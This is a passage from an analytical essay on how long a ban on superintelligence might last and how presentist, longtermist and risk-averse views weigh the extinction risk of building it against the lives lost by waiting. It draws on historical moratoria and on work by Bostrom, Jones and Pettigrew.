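| Some genetic engineering experiments, 1974 | Until scientists could assess the risks | Scientists replaced it with safety guidelines in 1975 |
| US funding for some dangerous virus experiments, 2014 | Until a review was complete | The government lifted it in 2017 and set up a new review process |
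| US sales of many semi-automatic "assault weapons", 1994 | 10 years | It lapsed in 2004, when Congress did not renew it |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1970 | 25 years, then a decision | Member states made the treaty permanent in 1995 |
| US nuclear test explosions, 1992 | 9 months | Presidents extended it, and 30 years later the tests had not resumed |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Review by 1990 | **Still in force four decades later** |
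| US civil supersonic flight over land, 1973 | No end date | President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025 |
| US reprocessing of commercial nuclear fuel, 1977 | Indefinite | President Reagan lifted it in 1981, but **the industry did not return** |

The official length was a poor guide to how long these restrictions lasted. One halt that was meant to last nine months went on for decades, and an indefinite one ended within four years. The genetic engineering pause probably ended quickly because the scientists who had called for it wanted to resume their work and had a large say in when they could.

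The whaling moratorium is the most worrying precedent for anyone who wants a temporary ban on superintelligence. It began when many whale populations had collapsed, and the whaling commission promised to reconsider it based on the best science. Some populations have since recovered, but many member states now oppose commercial whaling altogether, and ending the moratorium takes a three-quarters majority. A ban on superintelligence could likewise begin as a safety measure and continue because people had come to value human work or disliked the idea of very long lives.

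Nuclear fuel shows that repealing a ban may not undo it. Companies that had already lost money had little reason to build new plants that the next president might close. Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that investors are especially sensitive to risk when they cannot get their money back. Even the prospect of a legal change can have a large effect. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting on implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

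These examples are a small and uneven sample. None of the restrictions withheld anything as valuable as a cure for ageing, so the pressure to break or repeal a ban on superintelligence could be much greater. States may also cheat on a ban that stays in force, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

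Close referendums in US states since 1900 provide broader evidence. Just under 80% of the measures that narrowly passed were in place a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Most of the policies seem to have survived because people stopped paying attention to them after the vote, rather than because voters grew to like them. Policies that kept attracting interest were less likely to last. A ban on superintelligence would presumably attract a lot of interest, at least while many people believed they would die because of it.

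### The chance of living to see repeal

If a ban has a 1% chance of repeal each year, it lasts 100 years on average. At Ord's rate, that delay puts about one fifty-millionth of the reachable universe out of reach, a loss a longtermist can ignore. But if a person has a 2.5% risk of death each year, and so can expect to live another 40 years, her chance of seeing the ban lifted is only 1 / (1 + 2.5), or about 29%.

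| Yearly chance of repeal | Average length of the ban | Chance that another disaster destroys humanity first | Chance of seeing repeal, 10 years left | 40 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 9% | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| 1% | 100 years | 1% | 9% | **29%** | 38% |
| 5% | 20 years | 0.2% | 33% | 67% | 75% |
| 10% | 10 years | 0.1% | 50% | 80% | 86% |

The third column again uses an assumed 0.01% annual risk of extinction from other dangers. If the annual chance of repeal is 1%, the total risk from those dangers before repeal is still small, so a longtermist can accept such a ban if it lowers the risk from AI by a little more than one percentage point.

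Even a small chance of repeal makes a ban much better for people alive today. If superintelligence is safe by the time the ban ends, a 1% yearly chance of repeal raises their life expectancy under the ban from 40 years to about 429 and lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 69%. A ban with that chance of repeal is roughly as good for them as a halt of exactly 50 years.

The referendum record suggests a lower chance of repeal. If 80% of bans survive for a century, the yearly chance of repeal is about 0.2%, and a person with 40 years left has about an 8% chance of living to see it. The break-even risk is then 89%.

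The chance of repeal probably also falls as a ban gets older. Suppose half of all bans have a 10% yearly chance of repeal and the other half 0.1%. Most of the less durable bans end within a decade, so a ban still in force after 30 years has an over 95% chance of being the durable kind. Someone who hopes to benefit from superintelligence should therefore want an early opportunity to end the ban, before people take it for granted.

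### Writing an end into the law

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Supporters of a ban would then have to win a vote to keep it, instead of opponents having to win one to repeal it. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends reauthorization clauses for major treaties, especially those on the rights of digital minds and the use of resources in space. It also suggests an explicitly temporary ban on settling space, so that nobody makes irreversible decisions about it too soon.

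Such a rule matters most when many governments are involved. Suppose 20 governments belong to a treaty and each is 95% likely to vote for lifting a ban. If any one of them can block the change, the chance that they lift the ban is only 36%. If the ban instead expires unless all 20 renew it, and each is 95% likely to vote for renewal, the chance that it expires is 64%. The draft treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's website follows the first pattern.

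Renewal votes can become a formality. In 1996 Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. The provision lasted only one year, but Congress renewed it every year for more than 25 years. If a ban on superintelligence came up for renewal every five years and passed 90% of the time, it would last 50 years on average. A person with 40 years left would live through eight scheduled votes and have a 57% chance of seeing the ban lapse. If it passed 99% of the time, her chance would be 8%.

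A sunset clause also carries the opposite danger, that a legislative deadlock could let the ban lapse while superintelligence was still deadly. A mistaken renewal leads to some deaths but can be corrected at the next vote, whereas a lapse may be impossible to correct once somebody has launched a superintelligence. Legislators could reduce this danger by letting the general ban expire while still requiring a licence for each powerful system. But a licensing agency could refuse every application, which would effectively continue the ban.

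Another approach is to state the conditions for ending the ban, as the *Statement on Superintelligence* does, but someone has to judge whether they have been met. Bostrom thinks allowing superintelligence once it meets a safety standard might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that the standard could be hard to write precisely enough. He adds that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A government that would keep the ban whatever the tests showed would gain nothing from running them.

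Legislators may want to promise that the danger will stay below some limit and that the delay will end by some date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows why they might have to break one of these promises. Its main scenario begins with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Getting from the first to the second takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows a year's delay, so developers have 30 months. Without more safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. If they use all the available computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17.

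If safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, the same task takes 34 months, which is past the deadline. Nobody has measured its productivity, and Gan relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments instead of data. A regulator who wants to guarantee both the limit and the date has to know in advance that safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

A law with both a safety condition and an end date therefore has to specify which takes priority. A longtermist should usually favor the safety condition, because she loses little by waiting as long as research continues and the ban is likely to end eventually. An 80-year-old has good reason to favor the end date, even if superintelligence is still fairly dangerous by then.

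## How the verdict changes for generations born under a ban

An end date works only if the people in charge when it arrives want to end the ban, and they may not be the people who chose the date. Presentists count everyone alive at the time of choice, and that group changes as people die and others are born. A presentist can therefore approve a plan that presentists a century later will condemn, even if everything in between happens as she expected.

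### A ban that starts in 120 years

Suppose nobody can build superintelligence for another 120 years, but it will then be perfectly safe. Governments can sign a treaty today that would permanently ban it starting when the 120 years are up. Signing would also settle a dispute over medicines, which would give everyone now alive one extra day of life.

Only one person is known to have lived past 120, so we can suppose that one in a million of today's eight billion people will still be alive when the ban starts. Those 8,000 people each lose the 1,360 extra years in Bostrom's model. The average loss across everyone alive today is half a day. A presentist should sign, because this is less than the day gained by signing.

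When the ban starts, a different eight billion people are alive, and each of them loses 1,360 years. Their total loss is about 11 trillion years, half a million times the 22 million years the signing generation gained. A presentist alive then will call the treaty a disaster, even though she holds the same theory as the people who signed it and knows no more than they did.

Other views give different answers on the day of signing.

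| View | Verdict today | Verdict when the ban starts |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | **sign** | **repeal** |
| Necessitarianism, if signing changes who is born | sign | repeal |
| Necessitarianism, if the same people are born either way | refuse | repeal |
| Total view | refuse | repeal |

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines person-affecting views as those on which the moral importance of someone's welfare depends on her temporal or modal status, meaning when she exists or whether she exists in every possible outcome. Both can change. Once a person who might never have existed is alive, she exists whatever anybody does next, so necessitarianism can reverse its verdict just as presentism does. On the total view neither status matters, so the verdict changes only if the facts change.

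Some philosophers add up only the welfare of people who will actually exist. W. V. Quine held a view of this kind, which Gustafsson (2024) criticises in *The Need for Merely Possible People*. If signing the ban changes who is born, whichever choice governments make is right on this view, so it can't help them decide. If they sign, the people who live under the ban are actual, and their good lives count in favour of signing. If they refuse, a different eight billion people are actual, and their much longer lives count in favour of refusing.

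### When later generations agree

Presentists at different dates need not disagree. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r),

where m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and r is the rate at which the risk falls. With a death rate of 2.5% and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the limit is 18.6%. The formula doesn't mention the date or who is alive. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. Five years later the risk is 29.5%, and people who do the calculation afresh get a wait of 4.4 years, so they confirm the original date even if many of them were not alive when their predecessors chose it.

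The limit changes when the rates change. If medicine halved the death rate, the limit would drop to 10%. If safety research slowed from 10% a year to 1%, the limit would rise to 69%. People who change their plans for these reasons are responding consistently to new information.

It also changes when the people who count are unusually young or old. The next table applies the same formula to people of particular ages, using the rich-country death rates from earlier.

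| Whose interests count | Yearly death rate | Risk at which they should launch |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 30 | 0.07% | **never launch** |
| People aged 40 | 0.17% | 0.9% |
| People aged 60 | 0.94% | 7.6% |
| Average person in the model | 2.5% | 18.6% |
| People aged 80 | 5.3% | 33% |

A 30-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence would give her, so she loses nothing by waiting another year, and the launch becomes slightly safer. She won't want to wait forever, because she will age. But ageing alone doesn't make a person's plans inconsistent if she expects it. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a 40-year-old's best plan is to launch in 19 years, when the risk will be 6.9%, and at 59 she will still agree with that plan.

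### A new cohort with its own reasons to wait

Bostrom suggests in footnote 20 of his paper that the people with influence over a launch might always come from a group that is neither very old nor very sick and whose interests favour waiting for decades. By the planned date, a new cohort with its own reasons for delay would have replaced them.

Suppose that at each launch date, the people in charge are a new group of 40-year-olds who care only about their own life expectancy.

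| People in charge | Risk when they take over | Wait they choose | Risk at their planned launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50% | 19 years | 6.9% |
| Second group | 6.9% | 9 years | 2.7% |
| Third group | 2.7% | 4.6 years | 1.6% |
| Fourth group | 1.6% | 2.5 years | 1.3% |

The waits get shorter, and after about 38 years a new group would launch at once. The delay is twice as long as the first group planned, but it ends. If the people in charge were always 60, a planned wait of 10 years would become 18. If they were always 30, the first group would plan to launch in its early fifties, the second in its early forties, and later groups at even younger ages. But no group would ever launch, because a new set of 30-year-olds always gains by waiting a little longer. This result assumes superintelligence only lengthens life. If it also made life twice as good, even 30-year-olds would launch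 once the risk fell to about 0.3%.

Every group here does what is best for itself, but the delay harms everyone older. Someone who is 60 at the start has a 64% chance of surviving to the first group's launch date and a 6% chance of surviving 38 years.

Bostrom's swimmer, who balks at the cold water, has a different problem. He discounts hyperbolically, giving far too much weight to the next few moments, so his preferences conflict over time and he might thank a friend who pushed him in. Nobody in the table has this conflict. The first group still wants a launch after 19 years and objects, in retirement, when it doesn't happen. A rule that forced the second group to launch on time would overrule people who had never agreed to the date.

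### Launching before the successors take over

If the first group holds office for only ten years, it can foresee that its successors will put off the launch until year 38. It can either launch on its last day in office, when the risk is still 17%, or leave the decision to them.

| What the first group does | Chance that each member lives to the launch and survives it |
|---|---|
| Binds its successors to launch in year 19 | **86%** |
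| Launches on its last day in office | 80% |
| Leaves the decision to its successors | 60% |

If the group can't bind its successors, it should launch at a 17% risk, because those successors may be too cautious. Everyone in the group would be better off with a launch nine years later, at a 6.9% risk.

Gustafsson gives a more general version of this problem. You can create only Alice, with a well-being of 3, or take a path on which Bob will exist too. On that path, you later choose whether Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 5, or Alice gets 4 and Bob gets 1. Bob counts once his existence is settled, so you would choose the first option, because 2 + 5 is more than 4 + 1. If you foresee this while only Alice counts, you should create only her, with 3, even though another available sequence of choices would have given her 4.

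Gustafsson shows that picking the best whole plan without worrying about whether you will stick to it makes things worse. You set out for the 4, but once Bob's existence is settled, you owe him his share, and Alice ends up with 2. Similarly, the first group would get 60% if it trusted its successors to follow the plan.

Gustafsson directs the argument against views that count only actual people, but the first case works equally well against presentism if Alice is alive at the start and Bob is alive by the second choice. A second case is a problem only for the actual-people views. You can either give Alice 2 and never create Bob, or go on to a later choice between 1 for Alice with 7 for Bob, and 3 for Alice with no Bob. If you would create Bob at the later choice, he is actual on that path, and his 7 justifies creating him. Foreseeing that, you settle for Alice alone at 2, when you could have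 had her alone at 3. A presentist avoids this mistake because Bob isn't alive yet at the second choice, so she ignores him.

### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves a person where she began but poorer, even though each trade looks acceptable to her. *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* (Shah, 2022) applies the idea to the common intuition that we should make people happy but have no reason to create happy people.

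We can build such a pump from plans for the 22nd century. A planner must decide whether a million more people will live then, before any of them has been conceived. Under plan A they never exist, under plan B they each live 80 good years, and under plan C the same people live for centuries. She thinks adding happy people is neutral, so she swaps A for B at no charge. She then pays a little to swap B for C, because C is better for the people who exist under both. Finally, she swaps C for A at no charge, because she considers their existence neutral. She has paid to get back to A, and would do so again if offered the same swaps.

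*The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton, 1994) describes the logical fault that the pump exploits. If B and C are each exactly as good as A, then B and C must be equally good, but C is plainly better. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome, 2005) concludes that the intuition fails as a claim about which outcomes are better, though it may still hold as a claim about what we ought to do. Shah likewise directs the argument at ordinary intuitions and grants that many person-affecting views in the philosophical literature avoid it.

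Presentism is one view that escapes the money pump. At each date, a presentist ranks every plan by what it does for people then alive, so she wouldn't give up anything to swap B for C. She can be exploited only over time. If governments could negotiate their release from the 120-year treaty, its sponsor could offer everyone alive today an extra day of life for signing it, then demand a century of life from each of their descendants for release. Presentists would accept both offers. But the first generation keeps its day, so one group gains at another's expense, unlike in an ordinary money pump, where one person loses by her own standards.

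### Can a presentist defend herself?

Her boldest defence is that a group doesn't have to be consistent over time. Parents and children who want different things are different people, so their disagreement isn't irrational in the way that one person repeatedly reversing her plans would be. Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* considers whether each generation may favour those closest to it, much as we favour our own relatives. He finds several apparent limitations in this idea, but argues that they largely disappear when a decision concerns the global community as a whole, as a ban on superintelligence does.

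Partiality can justify giving later people less weight, but presentism gives them none. Broome and Morton find it very implausible that a community could be justified in ignoring outsiders' interests entirely. In the 120-year case, today's people gain 11 million years overall and later people lose 11 trillion, so anyone who gives a later person's year more than a millionth of the weight of her own should refuse to sign.

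The defence also suits self-interest better than morality. A treaty can easily serve one generation and hurt another. It is odder for a moral theory to imply that people are right to sign the treaty and that a later generation is right to abandon it, when the signers already knew everything the second judgement rests on.

Alternatively, a presentist can plan ahead for the change. The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a way to do this. Broome and Morton illustrate it with parents who have one child and are considering a second. If they stop at one, that child has a well-being of 5. If they have a second, they can give the first 6 and the second 1, or give each 4. Counting only the family that exists now, 6 and 1 looks best. But once the second child is born, both children count, and 4 each is better.

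Dasgupta would have the parents first rule out the 6 and 1 split, because the enlarged family would reject it. They then compare the 5 with the two 4s, giving extra weight to the family they already have. If an unborn child counts for less than a quarter as much as an existing family member, they should stop at one. Dasgupta keeps the same idea in a later book, *Time and the Generations*. According to the review *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, the parents in the book know in advance that they will want to share equally with any children they have.

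The method works for the 120-year treaty if the same people are born either way, because the first step eliminates the treaty. If signing changes who is born, both options survive the first step and the verdict again depends on the weight. Broome and Morton add two objections. The first is that it would be naive to assume that each generation will do what it ought, so a plan that relies on this may fail. The second is that if the parents could fix the children's shares before the second child was conceived, they plausibly ought still to choose 4 each. The later family's standard then decides the matter, and it becomes unclear what it means to say that 6 and 1 is better by the parents' own standard.

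### Whom can people born under a ban blame?

On person-affecting views, a woman born in 2150 under a permanent ban has a complaint mainly against the officials who keep it in force during her lifetime, rather than the people who enacted it. She can't easily complain about its enactment, since without the ban she would almost certainly never have existed. But she is alive whatever the later officials decide, and if superintelligence has become safe, their refusal to lift the ban may shorten her life by more than a thousand years.

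People born under the ban can sometimes object to what its founders did. If the founders hid a clause in the treaty that made repeal impossible, and nobody noticed it for a century, the clause would have had no effect on who was born, and everyone it bound could object to it. The philosopher William Grey explains obligations to the future by impersonal principles "subject to retroactive person-affecting constraints", which would presumably let people, once they exist, make claims about earlier decisions.

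Some person-affecting views condemn the founders more directly. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* considers a choice between creating Amy, whose life would be barely good (welfare 1), and creating Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (welfare 100). "Narrow" views permit either, while "wide" views require creating Bobby. A ban that replaces a long-lived generation with a different, shorter-lived one resembles choosing Amy, so a wide view counts against it. Thornley objects that wide views make right and wrong depend on things that seem irrelevant, such as a chance we had long ago to create someone happier, or the number of levers we must pull to carry out a choice. A government that shortened the next generation's lives through two laws passed decades apart might escape blame it would have deserved for doing so through one law.

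A theory can also give complaints too much weight. Suppose it counts against creating someone that she could have been better off, while the good in her life counts for nothing. Thornley points out that having twins would then be wrong, because however parents divide their attention, each twin could have had more of it. By the same reasoning, the surest way to avoid complaints from people born under a ban would be to have no more children. Anyone who finds this absurd must accept that a good life makes up for at least some of what the ban takes away.

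### What this means for a ban's survival

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* observes that present people can narrow the options of future people, while remote future people cannot affect the well-being of anyone alive now. It also allows that people may have interests in what happens after they die. A founder of the ban who devoted her life to keeping humanity as it is might have such an interest in its continuing, but it is hard to see how that interest could outweigh the lives of everyone then living.

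The founders would also be a small minority. If the population stays at eight billion and people live for 80 years, about 100 billion people will be born during a 1,000-year ban, over 12 times as many as were alive to vote on it. Founders who use consent to justify the ban therefore need each new generation to consent too. A vote every 20 years or so would provide that consent, and including the old and the sick would ensure that people young enough to wait don't decide alone.

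For a longtermist, such votes are dangerous. A generation of presentists with the average death rate in Bostrom's model would lift the ban and launch at a risk of 18.6%, when another 20 years of the same research would have cut the risk to about 2%. A longtermist founder therefore has a strong reason to make the ban hard for them to repeal, while a presentist founder has hardly any reason to care how hard repeal will be after her death. But the longtermist, who is the most tempted to make the ban unbreakable, also has the most to lose on the total view if nobody ever lifts it.

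## What risk aversion changes

The break-even risks so far assume that people should choose whichever option is better on average, but few of us do. Bostrom doubts that many people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them at once on tails, even if heads also brought an extra $10,000 or another year of life.

A person could refuse that coin toss for several reasons, and people call all of them risk aversion. She might think that her next 40 years would be worth more than the 40 after them (diminishing value). She might value every year equally but give extra weight to the worst that could happen (risk weighting). Or she might suspect that the coin is biased and dislike not knowing the odds (ambiguity aversion). These attitudes affect the case for a permanent ban differently.

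### If later years are worth less

Bostrom represents diminishing value by giving a life with x remaining years the value

x<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ),

where γ is the curvature. When γ is 0, every year counts equally, and as γ rises, later years add less. Studies in health economics typically put γ between 0.15 and 0.35, and his main figure is 0.26. He uses the function to find the best date for a launch, but we can also apply it to the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. With 1,400 years after a success and 40 under a ban, building is better when the risk p satisfies

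p < 1 − (40 / 1,400)<sup>1−γ</sup>.

| Curvature | No discounting | 1.5% discount rate | 3% discount rate | 3%, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 61% | 44% | 72% |
| 0.15 | 95% | 55% | 39% | 66% |
| 0.26 | **93%** | 50% | **35%** | 61% |
| 0.35 | 90% | 46% | 32% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 9% | 6% | 12% |

Within the range the studies support, the discount rate matters much more than the curvature. Without discounting, raising the curvature from 0 to 0.35 lowers the break-even risk by seven percentage points. A 3% discount rate lowers it by more than 50. Discounting also sharply reduces the value of additional years. At 3%, even an endless life is worth only as much as 33 undiscounted years, whereas at a curvature of 0.26, 1,400 years are still worth about 14 times as much as 40.

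Curvature also lengthens the best wait a little. Without discounting, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a curvature of 0.26 extends the best wait from 9.4 years to nearly 12. This lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 15%.

The published curvatures may be too low for a gamble this large. With a curvature of 0.26, someone with 40 years left should accept the coin toss if heads gave her 102 years, and many people would surely still refuse. Anyone who would refuse it even for 1,400 years has a curvature above 0.8. Nobody has lived that long, so it is hard to say which answer to trust.

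At a curvature of 1 or more, the formula makes immediate death infinitely bad. No prize could then justify even a one-in-a-trillion risk of it, and nobody lives by that rule. This happens because the formula counts only the years a person has left, so dying now leaves her with zero. If we also count the years she has already lived, high curvature gives reasonable answers. A 30-year-old then compares total lives of 30, 70 and 1,430 years.

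| Curvature, counting the whole life | Break-even risk, age 30 with 40 years left | Break-even risk, age 70 with 10 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 96% |
| 2 | **42%** | **87%** |
| 3 | 18% | 77% |

Strong risk aversion of this kind therefore leads to different verdicts for the young and the old. The 70-year-old has less to lose because she has already had most of the years that matter most.

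### Is a life full at seventy?

The value of a life might also have an upper limit. If another 40 years would give someone a share s of the best life she could have, her break-even risk can't exceed 1 − s, whatever superintelligence offers. Bostrom checks his results with a second function that has such a limit. The limit is high, so 40 years reach only about 15% of it, and the break-even risk without discounting is 85%.

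The "full cup" view, on which life beyond about 70 adds little, sets the limit much lower. On a strict version, years after 70 count for nothing. With the rich-country death rates used earlier, a 30-year-old can already expect to live 37.6 of the 40 years before her 70th birthday. Superintelligence would raise that only to 39.4, so she should accept a risk of no more than 5%. If superintelligence also made life twice as good, she could accept a risk of up to 52%.

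A small departure from the strict version changes the result a great deal, because there are so many years after 70.

| Value of a year after 70, compared with a year before | Break-even risk for a 30-year-old |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 10% | **78%** |

Many people who like the idea of a complete life would probably say that a healthy year at 90 is worth at least a tenth as much as one at 50. If so, they should tolerate a high risk, unless they also discount the future or think that extra centuries count for even less than extra decades. By itself, the idea of a complete life supports a ban at modest levels of risk only if more years would add almost nothing to a life that is already complete.

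Bostrom distinguishes this view from the similar "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which holds that people who die before reaching a normal lifespan have missed their fair share of life. If living to 500 became normal, the fair share would presumably rise to 500, so someone can believe in fair innings and still want the extra centuries. Bystanders may also be poor judges of what old people want. In the 1998 hospital study of patients over 80, the people who made decisions on patients' behalf systematically underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time for better health. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less time.

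### Money runs out of value before life does

Economists more often apply curvature to money, as Jones (2023) did in *The A.I. Dilemma*. His results look far more cautious than Bostrom's.

In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society has to decide when to stop using it. At a curvature of 1, society should keep using AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a total risk of 33%. At a curvature of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, even at a curvature of 1.

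Those answers are for people with average American incomes. Poor people gain more from growth, so they should accept more risk. At a curvature of 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, someone with half the average American's consumption should want to use the AI for about five years, at a total risk of about 10%.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and the death rate is 1%. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or people become infinitely rich immediately. The percentages below are the highest extinction risks that society should accept.

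| Curvature over money | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | **4.9%** | 7.1% | **29%** | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth can make life at most 17% better. Jones sets his figures so that a year of life is worth six times what an average American consumes in a year. On his scale, a year at today's average income has a value of 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. For superintelligence to make life twice or ten times as good, it would have to bring better health, better company or something else that people can't simply buy more of now. If wealth were the only improvement, the presentist's break-even risk at a 3% discount rate would rise from 44% to 52%, well short of the 72% for a life twice as good.

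Halving the death rate matters so much because the model values extra years of life linearly. Apart from discounting, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200 almost doubles its value. If we ignore wealth, Jones's model reduces to the same formula as Bostrom's discounted one. With an effective discount rate of 1% and a death rate that falls from 1% to 0.5%, the break-even risk is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. With a 3% discount rate and Bostrom's death rates, it is the familiar 44%.

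The two economic models differ mainly in their assumptions about what AI would provide. A cautious person who expects it to bring only wealth should refuse a risk of more than a few percent. If she also expects it to bring much longer lives, aversion to losing money is no longer a reason for a ban, and she would have to argue instead that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before.

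When Jones gave the distant future much more weight, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 fell from 7% to 3% for infinite wealth alone, because more was at stake. With the death rate halved as well, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%. This is because births in the model continue at the same rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. Jones also tried a simpler world with a fixed number of births each year, where doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%. But a longtermist has little reason to accept the assumption in both calculations that people who refused AI would never lengthen their lives by other means, however many centuries they had.

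### Extra weight on the worst outcome

Diminishing value can't explain every cautious choice. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit one nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second is slightly better on average, but choosing the first seems sensible.

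The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice. Ordinary expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Buchak's risk-weighted version starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a reduced probability of doing at least that well. A common way to reduce the probability is to raise it to a power k above 1. If k is 1.5, an even chance counts as 0.5<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 0.35, so Sheila would value the even chance of 100 birds about the same as 35 certain birds. Pettigrew calls this moderate risk aversion.

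With risk weighting, a presentist who values every year equally should prefer building superintelligence to a ban when (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> × 1,400 is more than 40. The break-even risk is 91% when k is 1.5 and 83% when k is 2. At a 3% discount rate, the figures are 32% and 25%. Moderate risk weighting therefore has about the same effect as a curvature of one third, and the discount rate still changes the break-even risk more.

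### Unknown odds

Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red ball. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer the first urn, even if they would be just as happy to bet on black, because they dislike not knowing the odds.

The risk from superintelligence is like the second urn because its probability is unknown. The seven equally likely risks in Bostrom's model of safety tests average 50%, and before any tests his decision-maker treats them much like a known risk of 50%. Someone averse to ambiguity would give extra weight to the highest of the seven, 99%. If she based her choice on a mixture of the average and the 99%, how much weight would the 99% need before she preferred a permanent ban?

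Without discounting or curvature, a presentist would have to put 96% of the weight on the pessimistic end of the range. With a 3% discount rate, a curvature of 0.26 and life twice as good, 23% would be enough. Ambiguity aversion can therefore decide the verdict for a presentist whose break-even risk is already near the middle of the range.

Risk aversion favours a ban for people alive today because demographers know fairly well how long they will live without superintelligence. Longtermists have no comparable estimate, since nobody knows the chance that humanity would survive for a million years under a ban, or settle the stars with tool AI. If value is proportional to the number of lives, and people without superintelligence never left the solar system, a ban would be worth far less than a billionth of humanity's potential, while building superintelligence at a 99% risk would still be worth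 1% of it. A longtermist who always prepares for the worst possible odds should then build it.

### Which option is safe for a longtermist?

A permanent ban looks like the cautious choice if it guarantees a modest future. Let f again be the share of the possible value that people could reach under the ban, and s the probability that they survive to reach it. If extinction is worth nothing, and a longtermist weights risks in Buchak's way, she should prefer the ban when the risk from AI is above

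1 − s × f<sup>1/k</sup>.

| Future under the ban | Risk-neutral | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the value, certain (f = 0.01, s = 1) | 99% | 95% | **90%** |
| Half the value, even chance of survival (f = 0.5, s = 0.5) | 75% | 69% | 65% |
| 90% of the value, 90% chance of survival (f = 0.9, s = 0.9) | 19% | 16% | 15% |
| All the value, even chance of survival (f = 1, s = 0.5) | 50% | 50% | **50%** |

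Risk weighting makes no difference in the last row because both options are gambles on the same outcome. It strengthens the case for a ban only when the ban offers a better chance of a less valuable outcome. A longtermist who expects engineered pandemics or nuclear war to wipe out humanity within a few centuries has no reason based on risk aversion to choose the ban, even though building superintelligence feels more reckless.

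Reasonable caution also cannot justify a ban when f is tiny. If a ban is certain to deliver one billionth of our potential, a 50% risk justifies it only if k is at least about 30. With k that high, Sheila would give up an even chance of 100 birds for a guaranteed millionth of a bird.

### The long miserable future

The calculation changes if some outcomes are worse than extinction. Pettigrew argues that a moderately risk-averse longtermist might then have to favour human extinction.

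In his model, a donor can do nothing, support a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or support a Quiet End Foundation that makes a painless extinction more likely. Supporting either charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The model includes four possible futures for humanity.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 |
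| A middling future | 10<sup>11</sup> | almost 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1% |
| A billion miserable years | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million |

The happy billion years are 100 times as likely as the miserable ones, so the Happy Future Fund is best on an ordinary average. But if k is 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls to about one in 32 million and the weight on the miserable one rises to about one in 7 million. The worst outcome then counts nearly five times as much as the best, so the Quiet End Foundation comes out ahead.

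Pettigrew tried other figures and found that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction. It is less robust if art, science and other achievements add value to the happy future without making the miserable one worse. When k is 1.5, multiplying the value of the happy future by more than 2.5 reverses it, but when k is 1.6, even multiplying that value by eight does not.

Pettigrew also argues that donors who aren't risk-averse may have to follow the same advice. In his example, eight hikers are roped together below a dangerous section of a mountain. Their leader can't consult them, but she knows that five would want to continue and three would rather go down. He thinks she should turn back, and concludes that when a choice might harm others, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, he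 argues that their caution should guide everyone's decisions about the long run. He doesn't insist on this conclusion, and says many readers will take it as proof that something is wrong with longtermists' account of value.

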